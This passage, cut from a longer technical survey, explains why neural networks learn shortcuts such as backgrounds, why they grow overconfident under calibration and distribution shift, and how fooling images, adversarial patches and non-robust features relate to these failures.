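| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

At the start of training, every example has a margin near 0 and a pull of about 0.5. Suppose the network quickly learns to use grass, which raises the margin of a cow on grass to 4. The pull on that example falls to 0.018, so the cow's outline now gets about a twenty-eighth of the correction it got at the start. The network barely learns the outline, even though the outline still predicts the label as well as before.

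*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined it in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first in the data reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both. The proof covers two-category classification by networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models.

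Suppose a network is trained to predict the best moves from a book of chess games in which red arrows mark them. It could learn chess or learn to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows perfectly, it makes no more errors that training could use to teach it chess.

If starvation comes from large margins, keeping the margins small should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on the size of the network's scores. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training pictures, so gender can serve as a shortcut. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% and lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%.

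In a second experiment, the label depended on whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and the digit's colour usually matched the label in the training data but rarely in the test data. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network with the penalty still learned colour, and it did as badly as the ordinary one on blank coloured pictures. But it was much less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

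The evidence has weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that they used the test data to help choose the penalty strength for the digit task, and they tuned four settings for CelebA. They also deliberately made a quarter of the digit labels wrong, so shape could predict the label correctly at most 75% of the time, while colour matched it in 80% to 90% of the training pictures. Colour was therefore the better cue, and a network would have had reason to use it even without starvation. CelebA is the fairer test because hair colour determines the label.

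Starvation is also incomplete when the training data contain cue conflicts. In the example of the thousand photographs, suppose instead that shape is a perfect cue and the network has so far learned only the background. Its margins would settle at about 2.94 for the 950 photographs in which the background agrees with the label and −2.94 for the 50 in which it doesn't. The two groups' pulls on the background weight then cancel (950 × 0.05 = 50 × 0.95 = 47.5), but their pulls on the shape weight add up to 95, compared with 500 at the start of training. The network should therefore keep learning shape at about a fifth of the original rate, with half of the remaining pull coming from the 50 conflicts. If it can eliminate those errors another way, much of the pressure to learn shape disappears.

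### Memorised exceptions and large margins

A network with enough parameters can get rid of those errors by memorising the conflicts, using details that no other picture shares. The ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds seems to have done this with its waterbirds on land. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, suggest that training tends towards the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. In the original version of the thousand photographs, where shape is 93% accurate, a background rule leaves 50 exceptions to memorise and a shape rule leaves 70.

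If this is right, a model too small to memorise should do better on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained models of different sizes, giving the rare groups extra weight so that each group counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network got 25.6% of its worst group wrong, and networks large enough to fit every training picture got more than 60% wrong. On Waterbirds, the best small model got 26.6% of its worst group wrong, and the best large model got 42.4% wrong. The larger models had better average accuracy on both datasets.

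They then reproduced the effect in a simulation. Large models stopped doing worse on the rare groups when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise or made conflicts as common as agreements. Discarding most of the common examples also worked much better than giving the rare ones extra weight. This fits the account well, because extra weight doesn't change how many examples a model using the shortcut has to memorise, whereas discarding common examples reduces the number it can get right without memorising them.

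Model size mattered only when training gave rare groups extra weight. With standard training, both small and large models did badly on the worst group. A small model that can't memorise the exceptions may get them wrong if they are too few to affect the average much, so memorisation can't fully explain why models rely on shortcuts.

Counting exceptions also fails to explain why a network would choose a shortcut over a perfect core feature, since the core feature leaves no exceptions to memorise. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) offers an explanation based on the size of the weights. Fitting only the few examples that conflict with the shortcut takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset with the core feature. A training procedure that tends towards small weights may therefore produce a network that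 uses the shortcut for most examples and something else for the rest.

When a linear model can separate the two categories completely, training it with the logistic loss makes its boundary converge to the maximum-margin solution. This solution gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

Suppose the core feature is always +1 or −1, the shortcut is +10 or −10, and each input also contains 10,000 random values unrelated to the label. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. Using the shortcut takes a weight of 0.1, because its values are ten times as large, and the sum is 0.01. Each example where the shortcut points to the wrong label then has a margin of −1 and needs another 2 to reach +1. The model can supply this with tiny weights on that example's random values, which add about 0.0004 to the sum.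 With ten such examples, the total is about 0.014. Doubling all the weights, to allow for chance resemblances between inputs, raises it only to 0.056, so the shortcut with memorised exceptions still has a far smaller sum than the 1 needed for the perfect cue.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that this happens when the shortcut rarely conflicts with the label, its values are large enough and there are enough random inputs. They also ran the experiment with 1,000 examples, 300 input values and a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The linear model fitted every training example. On new data, it correctly classified about 90% of the examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, but only about 30% of those where it conflicted.

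The model had fewer parameters than training examples, so the effect doesn't require a network that is huge or "overparameterised" in the usual sense. It does depend on the shortcut having large values, which Puli and colleagues chose to reflect the observation that networks usually learn shortcuts first. They assumed that the shortcut is more available, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, and then showed why a perfect cue doesn't displace it.

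The proposed remedy is a set of loss functions that penalise an example once its margin is too large, which pushes all the margins towards the same value. In the linear setting, a model with exactly equal margins can depend only on the core feature, because a shortcut raises the margin on most examples and lowers it on those where it points to the wrong label. The new loss functions also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

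### A proof for the XOR model

Most of the theory so far concerns linear models, or networks simplified until they behave much like linear ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) gives a proof for a small nonlinear network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure of adjusting the parameters after each small batch of examples.

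Every input in their model is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of cases. The remaining values are random. The core feature, the XOR of the first two values, always predicts the label correctly but is more complex than the shortcut. The network has two layers with ReLU units and trains on new examples at every step.

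At first the weights for both features grow at about the same percentage rate. The shortcut also gets a constant push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d, so it gets far ahead early. Once the shortcut determines the answers, most examples have large margins and contribute less to the gradient. The shortcut then grows more slowly, and the XOR feature almost stops growing. This is gradient starvation, derived here without reducing the network to a linear approximation.

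LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on inputs where it conflicts. This holds even after the network has trained on as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. The theorem requires an extreme correlation, in which λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d. A constant conflict rate of 5%, as in Waterbirds, doesn't meet this condition.

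The evidence for a constant λ is only preliminary. The shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.94 for λ = 0.05, as calculated above for the thousand photographs. The conflicts then still influence training enough for the XOR feature to grow. In simulations with 100 input values and a large enough λ, the network eventually learned XOR and classified the conflicts correctly. It also kept the shortcut, with some units responding to it and others to XOR.

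LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for when the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut in a single idealised neuron. If the weight for XOR starts at 0.01, this takes about 13 units of training time at λ = 0.1 and 59 at λ = 0.01. In this calculation, rarer conflicts considerably delay the XOR feature but don't prevent the neuron from learning it. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave open whether that is true of the whole network.

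### Where the accounts agree and differ

In all of these accounts, the shortcut has an early advantage, such as large values, a simple rule or a strong presence in the data, and too few training examples contradict it. The accounts differ on what keeps the core feature from catching up.

Hermann and colleagues prove that amplifying a cue doesn't bias a linear model towards it, yet the linear model of Puli and colleagues relied heavily on an amplified shortcut. The results likely differ because the first averages over the whole population of inputs, while the second concerns a limited training set with random values that the model can use to memorise examples where the cues conflict. If so, more data should reduce the bias in a linear model, but not necessarily in a nonlinear one. Training both kinds of model on the same cues with increasingly large training sets would test this.

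The XOR model rules out memorisation because the network never sees a fixed training set. The shortcut still dominates when conflicts are extremely rare, which supports starvation as a separate cause. When conflicts are more common, the simulations suggest that the core feature catches up. Memorisation may prevent this in a case like Waterbirds, where the network sees the same 240 exceptions (56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water) repeatedly until it has fitted them. One could test this by training identical networks, one on a fixed set of pictures and the other on a constant supply of new ones, with the same share of conflicts in each.

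The success of the proposed remedies is less informative. Pezeshki and colleagues penalise large scores to prevent starvation, and Puli and colleagues penalise large margins to make the shortcut less attractive. Both methods limit how large the network's scores can grow from the shortcut alone, so an improvement is compatible with either explanation.

Accounts of the role of margins also appear to conflict. Shah and colleagues found that networks rely on a simple cue even when this puts the boundary very close to the examples, whereas Puli and colleagues attribute this reliance to a preference for large margins. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the margin can be large in a network's hidden layers but small in the input, so that a tiny change to the input is enough to cross the boundary.

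The scrambling experiments show that the complex cues don't affect the output, but the hidden layers could still represent them. Later studies have found that networks often do learn core features without making much use of them. This finding fits the XOR simulations, in which separate units carried the two features, better than it fits the idea, suggested by starvation and extreme simplicity bias, that the network hardly learns the core feature at all.

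None of the accounts explains why the 100 copies of BERT relied on word overlap to such different degrees when their training differed only in its random elements. Each predicts which cue a network will tend to use, and in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments that tendency was nearly the same from run to run.

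## Why is the wrong answer given with high confidence?

High confidence in a wrong label can come from the training data, from counting one piece of evidence more than once, from the loss function, or from extrapolation to inputs unlike those in training. Several of these causes may contribute to the same wrong answer, so it is useful to separate them, because correcting one can leave the others in place.

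### Confidence that the training data justified

Suppose cows and camels are equally common in the training data, and the background indicates the right animal in 99% of the photographs and the animal's shape does so in 90%. Suppose also that the two cues fail independently. Out of 1,000 photographs, both cues are then right in 891 and both are wrong in 1. They conflict in the other 108, where the background is right in 99 and the shape in 9.

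An ideal reasoner who knew these counts and saw a cow-shaped animal on sand would put the odds of a camel at 99 to 9, a probability of 92%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because the background's odds of 99 to 1 for "camel" combine with the shape's odds of 9 to 1 against it to make 11 to 1. If the animal were a cow on a beach, the reasoner would therefore be 92% sure of the wrong label. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the new photograph comes from the same source as the old ones. In a source where the background agrees with the label only half the time, the background's label would be right in 10% of the photographs where background and shape conflict.

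If the background is right 95% of the time instead of 99%, the odds favor its label 95 to 45 when it conflicts with the shape, so an ideal reasoner would be 68% sure of that label. A classifier that ignored the shape would be 95% sure. The training data don't justify the extra 27 points, which come from ignoring the shape.

An ordinary calibration test can't distinguish the ideal reasoner from the other classifier. Both choose the background's label for every photograph, so both are right 95% of the time. The ideal reasoner is 99.4% confident when the cues agree and 68% confident when they conflict, which averages 95%. The other classifier is always 95% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated on the training source, even though the ideal reasoner is only 68% confident about a cow on sand and the other classifier is 95% confident.

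In the Waterbirds pictures, the core feature, the bird itself, always matches the label, so an ideal reasoner who looked at the bird would never be confidently wrong. Of the 3,554 training pictures with a land background, 3,498 show landbirds, so a calibrated classifier that uses only the background should give "landbird" a probability of 98% for every picture with a land background, including those that show waterbirds.

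A recent case may have a similar cause. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, whether classic optical illusions held in particular pictures. The models were almost always right about genuine illusions but did far worse than chance on pictures altered to remove the effect. Wang and Wang suggest that nearly all the illusion pictures in the training data were genuine. If so, "yes" was almost always the correct answer on those data. This is only a hypothesis, and the experiment did not measure the models' confidence.

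### Counting one cue twice

A cue that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1. If a classifier reads the same cue twice and treats the readings as independent, it multiplies the odds and gets 361 to 1, or 99.7%. The second reading added no information, but the calculated chance of error fell from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 360.

A classifier can become overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. In a photograph of a meadow, for example, the colour, the texture and each patch of grass all indicate the same background. Some classifiers count such evidence repeatedly by design. Naive Bayes, an old and simple method, multiplies the odds from every measurement as if the measurements were independent.

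A neural network adds contributions to a score, which is equivalent to multiplying odds. Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a score of 2.94, so counting the same evidence twice at full weight would give 5.89. But training adjusts the contributions together and penalises confident mistakes. If every training photograph contains two patches of grass that carry the same information, training can give each patch a contribution of 1.47, which makes the total correct. Overcounting returns when a new photograph has four such patches. The score is then 5.89 and the confidence 99.7%, although the photograph contains no more evidence than before.

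In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) found some evidence that repeating a pattern raises a network's confidence. They removed some of the copies from artificial images with many repeats, and in many images the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had evidently added a little to it. Repetition can be legitimate evidence for some objects, since a real remote control has many buttons, so the experiment can't establish how much of the increase was an error.

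### Training that keeps enlarging the scores

Standard training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. With two labels, this is the logistic loss from the previous section. The loss on an example is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at a margin of 4, and 0.0003 at a margin of 8. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up all the network's scores, which raises its confidence without changing any of its answers.

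Mistakes on the training data normally limit this growth. For the background rule that is right 95% of the time, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 95%. If the network memorises the exceptions, it no longer makes training mistakes that would limit its scores. Its confidence on new photographs can then rise well above 95%, although the background is still right only 95% of the time, as it was in training. The large margins also weaken the training signal for other cues, through the gradient starvation described earlier.

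*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports the same pattern in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The training used stochastic depth, a method that skips layers at random. Late in training, the network's error on test pictures fell from 29% to 27%, while its probabilities for those pictures got worse, as measured by cross-entropy loss. Networks with more layers, wider layers or a weaker penalty on large weights also tended to be worse calibrated, though the paper doesn't claim to have established the cause.

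The usual measure of the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The ResNet had an ECE of 12.7%.

A simple correction called temperature scaling removed most of it by dividing every score by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. In the earlier example with scores of 4 and 1, setting T to 2 reduces the scores to 2 and 0.5 and the confidence from 0.95 to 0.82. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples that the network didn't train on. For the ResNet, this reduced the ECE to 1.0%. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters gave an ECE of 20.1% because it overfitted the small set of examples.

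Because a single number corrected so much of the error, the ResNet's scores seem to have been too large by roughly the same factor everywhere. Temperature scaling suits this kind of error well because it divides all the scores by the same positive number. It never changes an answer, since the largest score stays the largest. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the scores always preserves the answer.

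### Extrapolation far from the training data

A network can also be very confident about inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this is nearly unavoidable for ReLU networks, at least when inputs can be arbitrarily large.

A ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero, so a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function within each one. Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing number α moves the input outwards along a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, every label's score changes at a constant rate as α increases. Unless two labels tie for the highest rate, the label with the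 highest rate leads the others by a growing margin, and its softmax probability approaches 100%.

Suppose the scores of two labels in that last region are 2α and 1.5α. The confidence is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20, although only the size of the input has changed. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two labels have scores that differ only by a constant throughout a region. A fixed temperature can slow this growth but can't prevent it, so the network still reaches the same confidence on a larger input.

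Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have an upper limit. They tested how much of the effect remains by scaling up pictures of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on almost all of these pictures.

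The CIFAR-10 network also gave high confidence to ordinary pictures from other collections. Its confidence averaged 95% on its own test pictures and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten categories. Additional training on noise, with a penalty for confident answers, lowered the average for house numbers to 26%. For CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the original training pictures, the average was still 76%. Training a network to give low confidence on noise evidently doesn't make it do the same for every unfamiliar object.

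Not all classifiers behave this way. A radial basis function network computes its scores from the distances between an input and stored training examples, and each example's influence fades with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that such a network gives every label nearly the same probability when an input is far from all the examples.

Extrapolation far from the training data is a poor explanation for high confidence in most cue conflicts. In a photo of a cow on a beach, for example, both the cow and the sand are common in the training set. Extrapolation matters more when a cue takes an extreme value or when someone designs an input to produce a large score.

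### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues designed such inputs. Their program started with arbitrary images and made random changes to them. For each category, it kept the image that had received the highest confidence so far from a trained network. The researchers had hoped to get recognisable pictures, but most of the results looked meaningless to people.

In fewer than 50 rounds, the program found unrecognisable images for every digit that a network trained on handwritten digits classified with 99.99% confidence. The researchers then tested AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, with two ways of generating images. One changed pixels independently and produced something like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 21.6%, though 45 categories had an image with at least 99%. The other produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, and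 its median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds.

The patterned images often contained recognisable features of the category. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. These cues appeared without the object they normally accompany. Both the static and the patterns were very unlike photographs, so distance from the training data can't by itself explain why the patterns scored so much higher. The static may have scored lower because random changes are a slow way to find high-scoring images pixel by pixel. When Nguyen and colleagues used the network's own gradients to adjust the pixels, they easily reached 99.99% confidence with images that were still mostly unrecognisable.

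A second network often gave a fooling image the same label, but with less confidence. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting points agreed on the label for about 64% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident in the same label for only about 6%. Averaging the probabilities of several networks should therefore help, though images evolved against an average of three different networks still reached a median confidence of 65%.

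The researchers also added fooling images to the training data as a separate category. This did not help the digit network, even after 15 repetitions. For the ImageNet network, median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of pattern generator into the fooling category. It had apparently learned to detect the generator's style, which is arguably a new shortcut.

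Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fooling images exist because an ordinary classifier learns only where to divide the categories. The region it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the part that real starfish pictures occupy, and the classifier labels any image deep inside that region with high confidence. A generative model also estimates how probable the image itself is, so it could discount fooling images. In 2014, generative models weren't good enough to test this on ImageNet.

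Generative classifiers have since improved greatly. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes classifiers that model the images in each category and choose the category under which a new image is most probable. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for standard training, both without pretraining. This supports the idea that modelling the whole image reduces reliance on shortcuts, but the study did not measure confidence. Hein and colleagues also cite findings that generative models can assign high probability to kinds of images they never trained on, so checking for low probability is not a dependable way to detect unfamiliar images.

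### Calibration when the data change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how calibration changed as the test data became less like the training data. They distorted the CIFAR-10 test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. A well-calibrated classifier would become less confident as its accuracy fell.

| Method | Median ECE on distorted pictures | ECE exceeded on a quarter of the distortions |
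|---|---|---|
| One network, unadjusted | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| One network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling, with the temperature set on undistorted pictures, worked well under mild distortion. It still helped under severe distortion, but the remaining error was large. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks did best, and five gave most of the benefit. On online ad-click data with some entries replaced at random, temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113.

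Blur damages many cues at once, while a cue conflict leaves the shortcut intact, so the advantage of averaging several networks' predictions may not carry over from blur to cue conflicts. Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes, and in the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, networks with different random starting points relied mostly on the same cues. If ten networks all rely on the background, they would all classify a cow on sand as a camel, and averaging their predictions would not correct the error.

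The networks in these experiments are old, and some newer ones behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation vision models tend to be underconfident on ordinary pictures. As distortion increases, their accuracy falls but so does their expected calibration error (ECE), whereas older models become overconfident. This is an improvement, but ECE can fall even if a model's confidence doesn't respond to the distortion. If a model is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 80%, and its accuracy falls to 80% while its confidence stays the same, its calibration will look perfect.

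Some recent models do less well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests large pretrained networks for satellite images. For one of them, under severe artificial cloud, temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the expected calibration error almost unchanged (0.403, compared with 0.400 before). Averaging several classifiers helped only partly. Using a final layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, so part of the problem depends on how the network turns its features into probabilities.

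Changes to training also help. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a training method that had a lower ECE than most of the methods it was compared with at every level of distortion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Mattei and Loureiro summarise earlier findings that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can damage calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning about a problem. This improved calibration on GPQA and TriviaQA, two question sets unlike those used in training, but noticeable errors remained.

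These studies mostly change the quality of the input or the subject of the questions. They don't separate out the cases where a shortcut and a core feature conflict, so a model could have a low average expected calibration error (ECE) and still give answers with very high confidence in those cases.

### Why rescaling cannot repair a cue conflict

Temperature scaling can lower a model's confidence to match its accuracy on data from the training source. If memorisation has pushed a background rule's confidence to 99.9%, but the rule is right on only 95% of examples from that source, fitting the temperature on those examples brings the confidence down to 95%. The rule is then calibrated on that data, so temperature scaling lowers its confidence no further, and the model still gives "camel" 95% for a cow on sand.

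Calibrating on very few examples can increase overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro point out that when the classifier gets all of them right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes it completely confident in every answer. A rule that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of classifying 20 random photographs without a mistake.

Choosing a higher temperature by hand doesn't help much either. If the background becomes uninformative in a new source, the ideal reasoner with the 95% background cue and the 90% shape cue still chooses the background's label when the cues conflict, and is right only 10% of the time. Setting T to 10 lowers its confidence in those answers from 68% to 52% but doesn't change them. When the cues agree, the same temperature lowers its confidence from 99% to 63%, which is too low because 90% of those answers are right.

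A classifier that uses only the background is harder to correct. It computes the same scores for a cow on sand and a camel on sand, so no formula applied to those scores could give them different confidences. Labelled photographs from the new source would show that the rule had failed, but adjusting the temperature still couldn't make the classifier's confidence match its accuracy. With two labels, confidence in the chosen label can't go below 50% at any positive temperature, and in a source where the correlation has nearly reversed, that label is right only 5% of the time.

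## Are adversarial examples the same failure?

A cow on a beach is an accidental cue conflict. An attacker can create one deliberately by adding something visible to the scene or by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Some of these attacks exploit a cue that normally predicts the label, as sand does for camels, while others exploit a peculiarity of one trained network. The classifier gives a confident wrong label in both cases, so telling them apart takes further experiments.

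### Patches and written words

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a classifier output a label the attacker chose. To make one, the attacker pastes an arbitrary pattern into many pictures, at different positions and sizes, and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the score of the chosen label. The attacker can then print the finished pattern on a sticker and place it next to an object, such as a banana, without touching the object or knowing in advance what the photograph will look like.

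The patch can work with the object in full view, because softmax only compares scores. If the banana raises the "banana" score to 10 and the patch raises the "toaster" score to 15, the network outputs "toaster" with 99.3% confidence. The search for a patch is similar to the one Nguyen and colleagues used for their fooling images, except that the attacker controls only part of the picture.

Written words can mislead models trained on pictures paired with captions. Shop signs, packaging and book covers tend to name the things they belong to, so a word in a picture often appears in the caption too, and a model can learn to treat writing as evidence about the object. If someone sticks a note with the word "piano" on a mug, the model may label the mug a piano. This attack requires no computation or access to the model. It is simply a cue conflict between the writing and the mug's shape.

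Patches are harder to categorise. The pattern might exaggerate cues that real toasters have, as the evolved "starfish" image did for starfish, or it might be something found in no photograph that happens to raise the toaster score. The same uncertainty applies to perturbations too small to see, which researchers have used in most of their experiments.

### How an invisible change can alter a label

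The attacker adds a perturbation δ, no larger than a limit ε, to an input x. Researchers measure its size in two main ways. Under an L∞ limit, no single value may change by more than ε, so a limit of 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Under an L2 limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each by only about 2 steps.

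The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the loss for the target label depends on each colour value, moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and shrinks the total change if it exceeds the limit. Repeating this a few dozen times is often enough.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 3,072 values a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the total increase is 4.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.09.

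Real networks are not linear, but they are often close enough to linear around a given picture for the attack to work. But the arithmetic doesn't explain what the weights respond to. They could respond to a faint pattern that real cats have and dogs lack, or be an accident of training.

### Predictive but brittle features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they use faint patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

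E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted perturbation of each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A non-robust feature is useful by the first formula, but its average in the second formula is negative.

Suppose a feature always equals +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Its average in the first formula is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the permitted perturbations can shift the feature by at most 0.3, the worst-case average is 0.5 and the feature is robust. If they can shift it by 1.5, the worst-case average is −0.7, so under attack the feature points to the wrong label. Standard training does not distinguish the two cases because its loss depends only on unperturbed inputs.

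To test whether the data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10. They started with an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on inputs perturbed to be as hard as possible for the current model. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same values as the training picture in the network's last hidden layer. They then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. The adjusted picture should carry the cues that the network uses, while its other features should be unrelated to the label.

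They trained a new network on these pictures in the standard way, without any attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure using the hidden layer of a standard network. The table gives accuracy on the original test pictures, with and without L2 perturbations.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
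| Standard, robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on robustified pictures resisted many attacks even though it was not trained on any. The control network resisted almost none, so rebuilding the pictures does not by itself produce robustness. Vulnerability must depend partly on which features the training pictures contain.

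The effect is weaker against other attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured 2.0% accuracy under an L∞ attack of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. This attack is considerably larger, since it can reach an L2 size of about 1.7, but "robustified" is still too strong a name for pictures that give so little protection against it. They conclude that the pictures still contain non-robust features.

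### A training set that looks mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They perturbed every training picture until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as correct. People could hardly see the changes, so the new training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

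They chose the wrong labels either at random or by a fixed rule that replaced each category with the next one. They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and fish.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

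The fixed rule, under which every cat carried the label "deer", gives the more convincing result. The network trained this way got 43.7% right on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test, where guessing would give 10%. If it had learned from the animals' visible shapes, it would have called cats deer and got almost everything wrong. It must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also occur in unaltered pictures.

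When the labels were random, visible cues could have contributed to the result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) explains that an attack can also nudge a robust feature slightly towards the assigned label. Since that feature was previously unrelated to the random labels, even a small nudge makes it weakly predictive. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone, and it scored 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test. When the labels followed the fixed rule, the same method scored 6.81%, below chance, so he found no evidence that robust features explain that result.

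Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, then collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, with the labels it had given them. Another network trained only on these unperturbed, mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In a further experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothes. A second network trained on those pictures and labels then classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy.

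Wallace concludes that the wrong labels transfer information from the old network to the new one, a process known as distillation. His results show that a mislabelled training set can teach a network something even without adversarial perturbations, but not that the perturbations lack useful features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the new network could do well on ordinary pictures only if the information it received was useful there. For example, if the old network labelled a horse "frog" because of a green background, the new network could learn that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

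The features may still be useful only for a particular way of learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust and non-robust features from networks trained on labelled pictures. They then trained other networks on these features using three methods that don't need labels: matching different versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, compared with training on the original pictures.

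In the worst case across all the training methods, the robust features kept 79.1% of the original accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the non-robust features kept 30.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the figures were 67.2% and 13.4%. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts". The result limits how generally useful these features are, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that they predict labels on new pictures, because a cue can predict a label well and still be of little help in filling in missing pixels.

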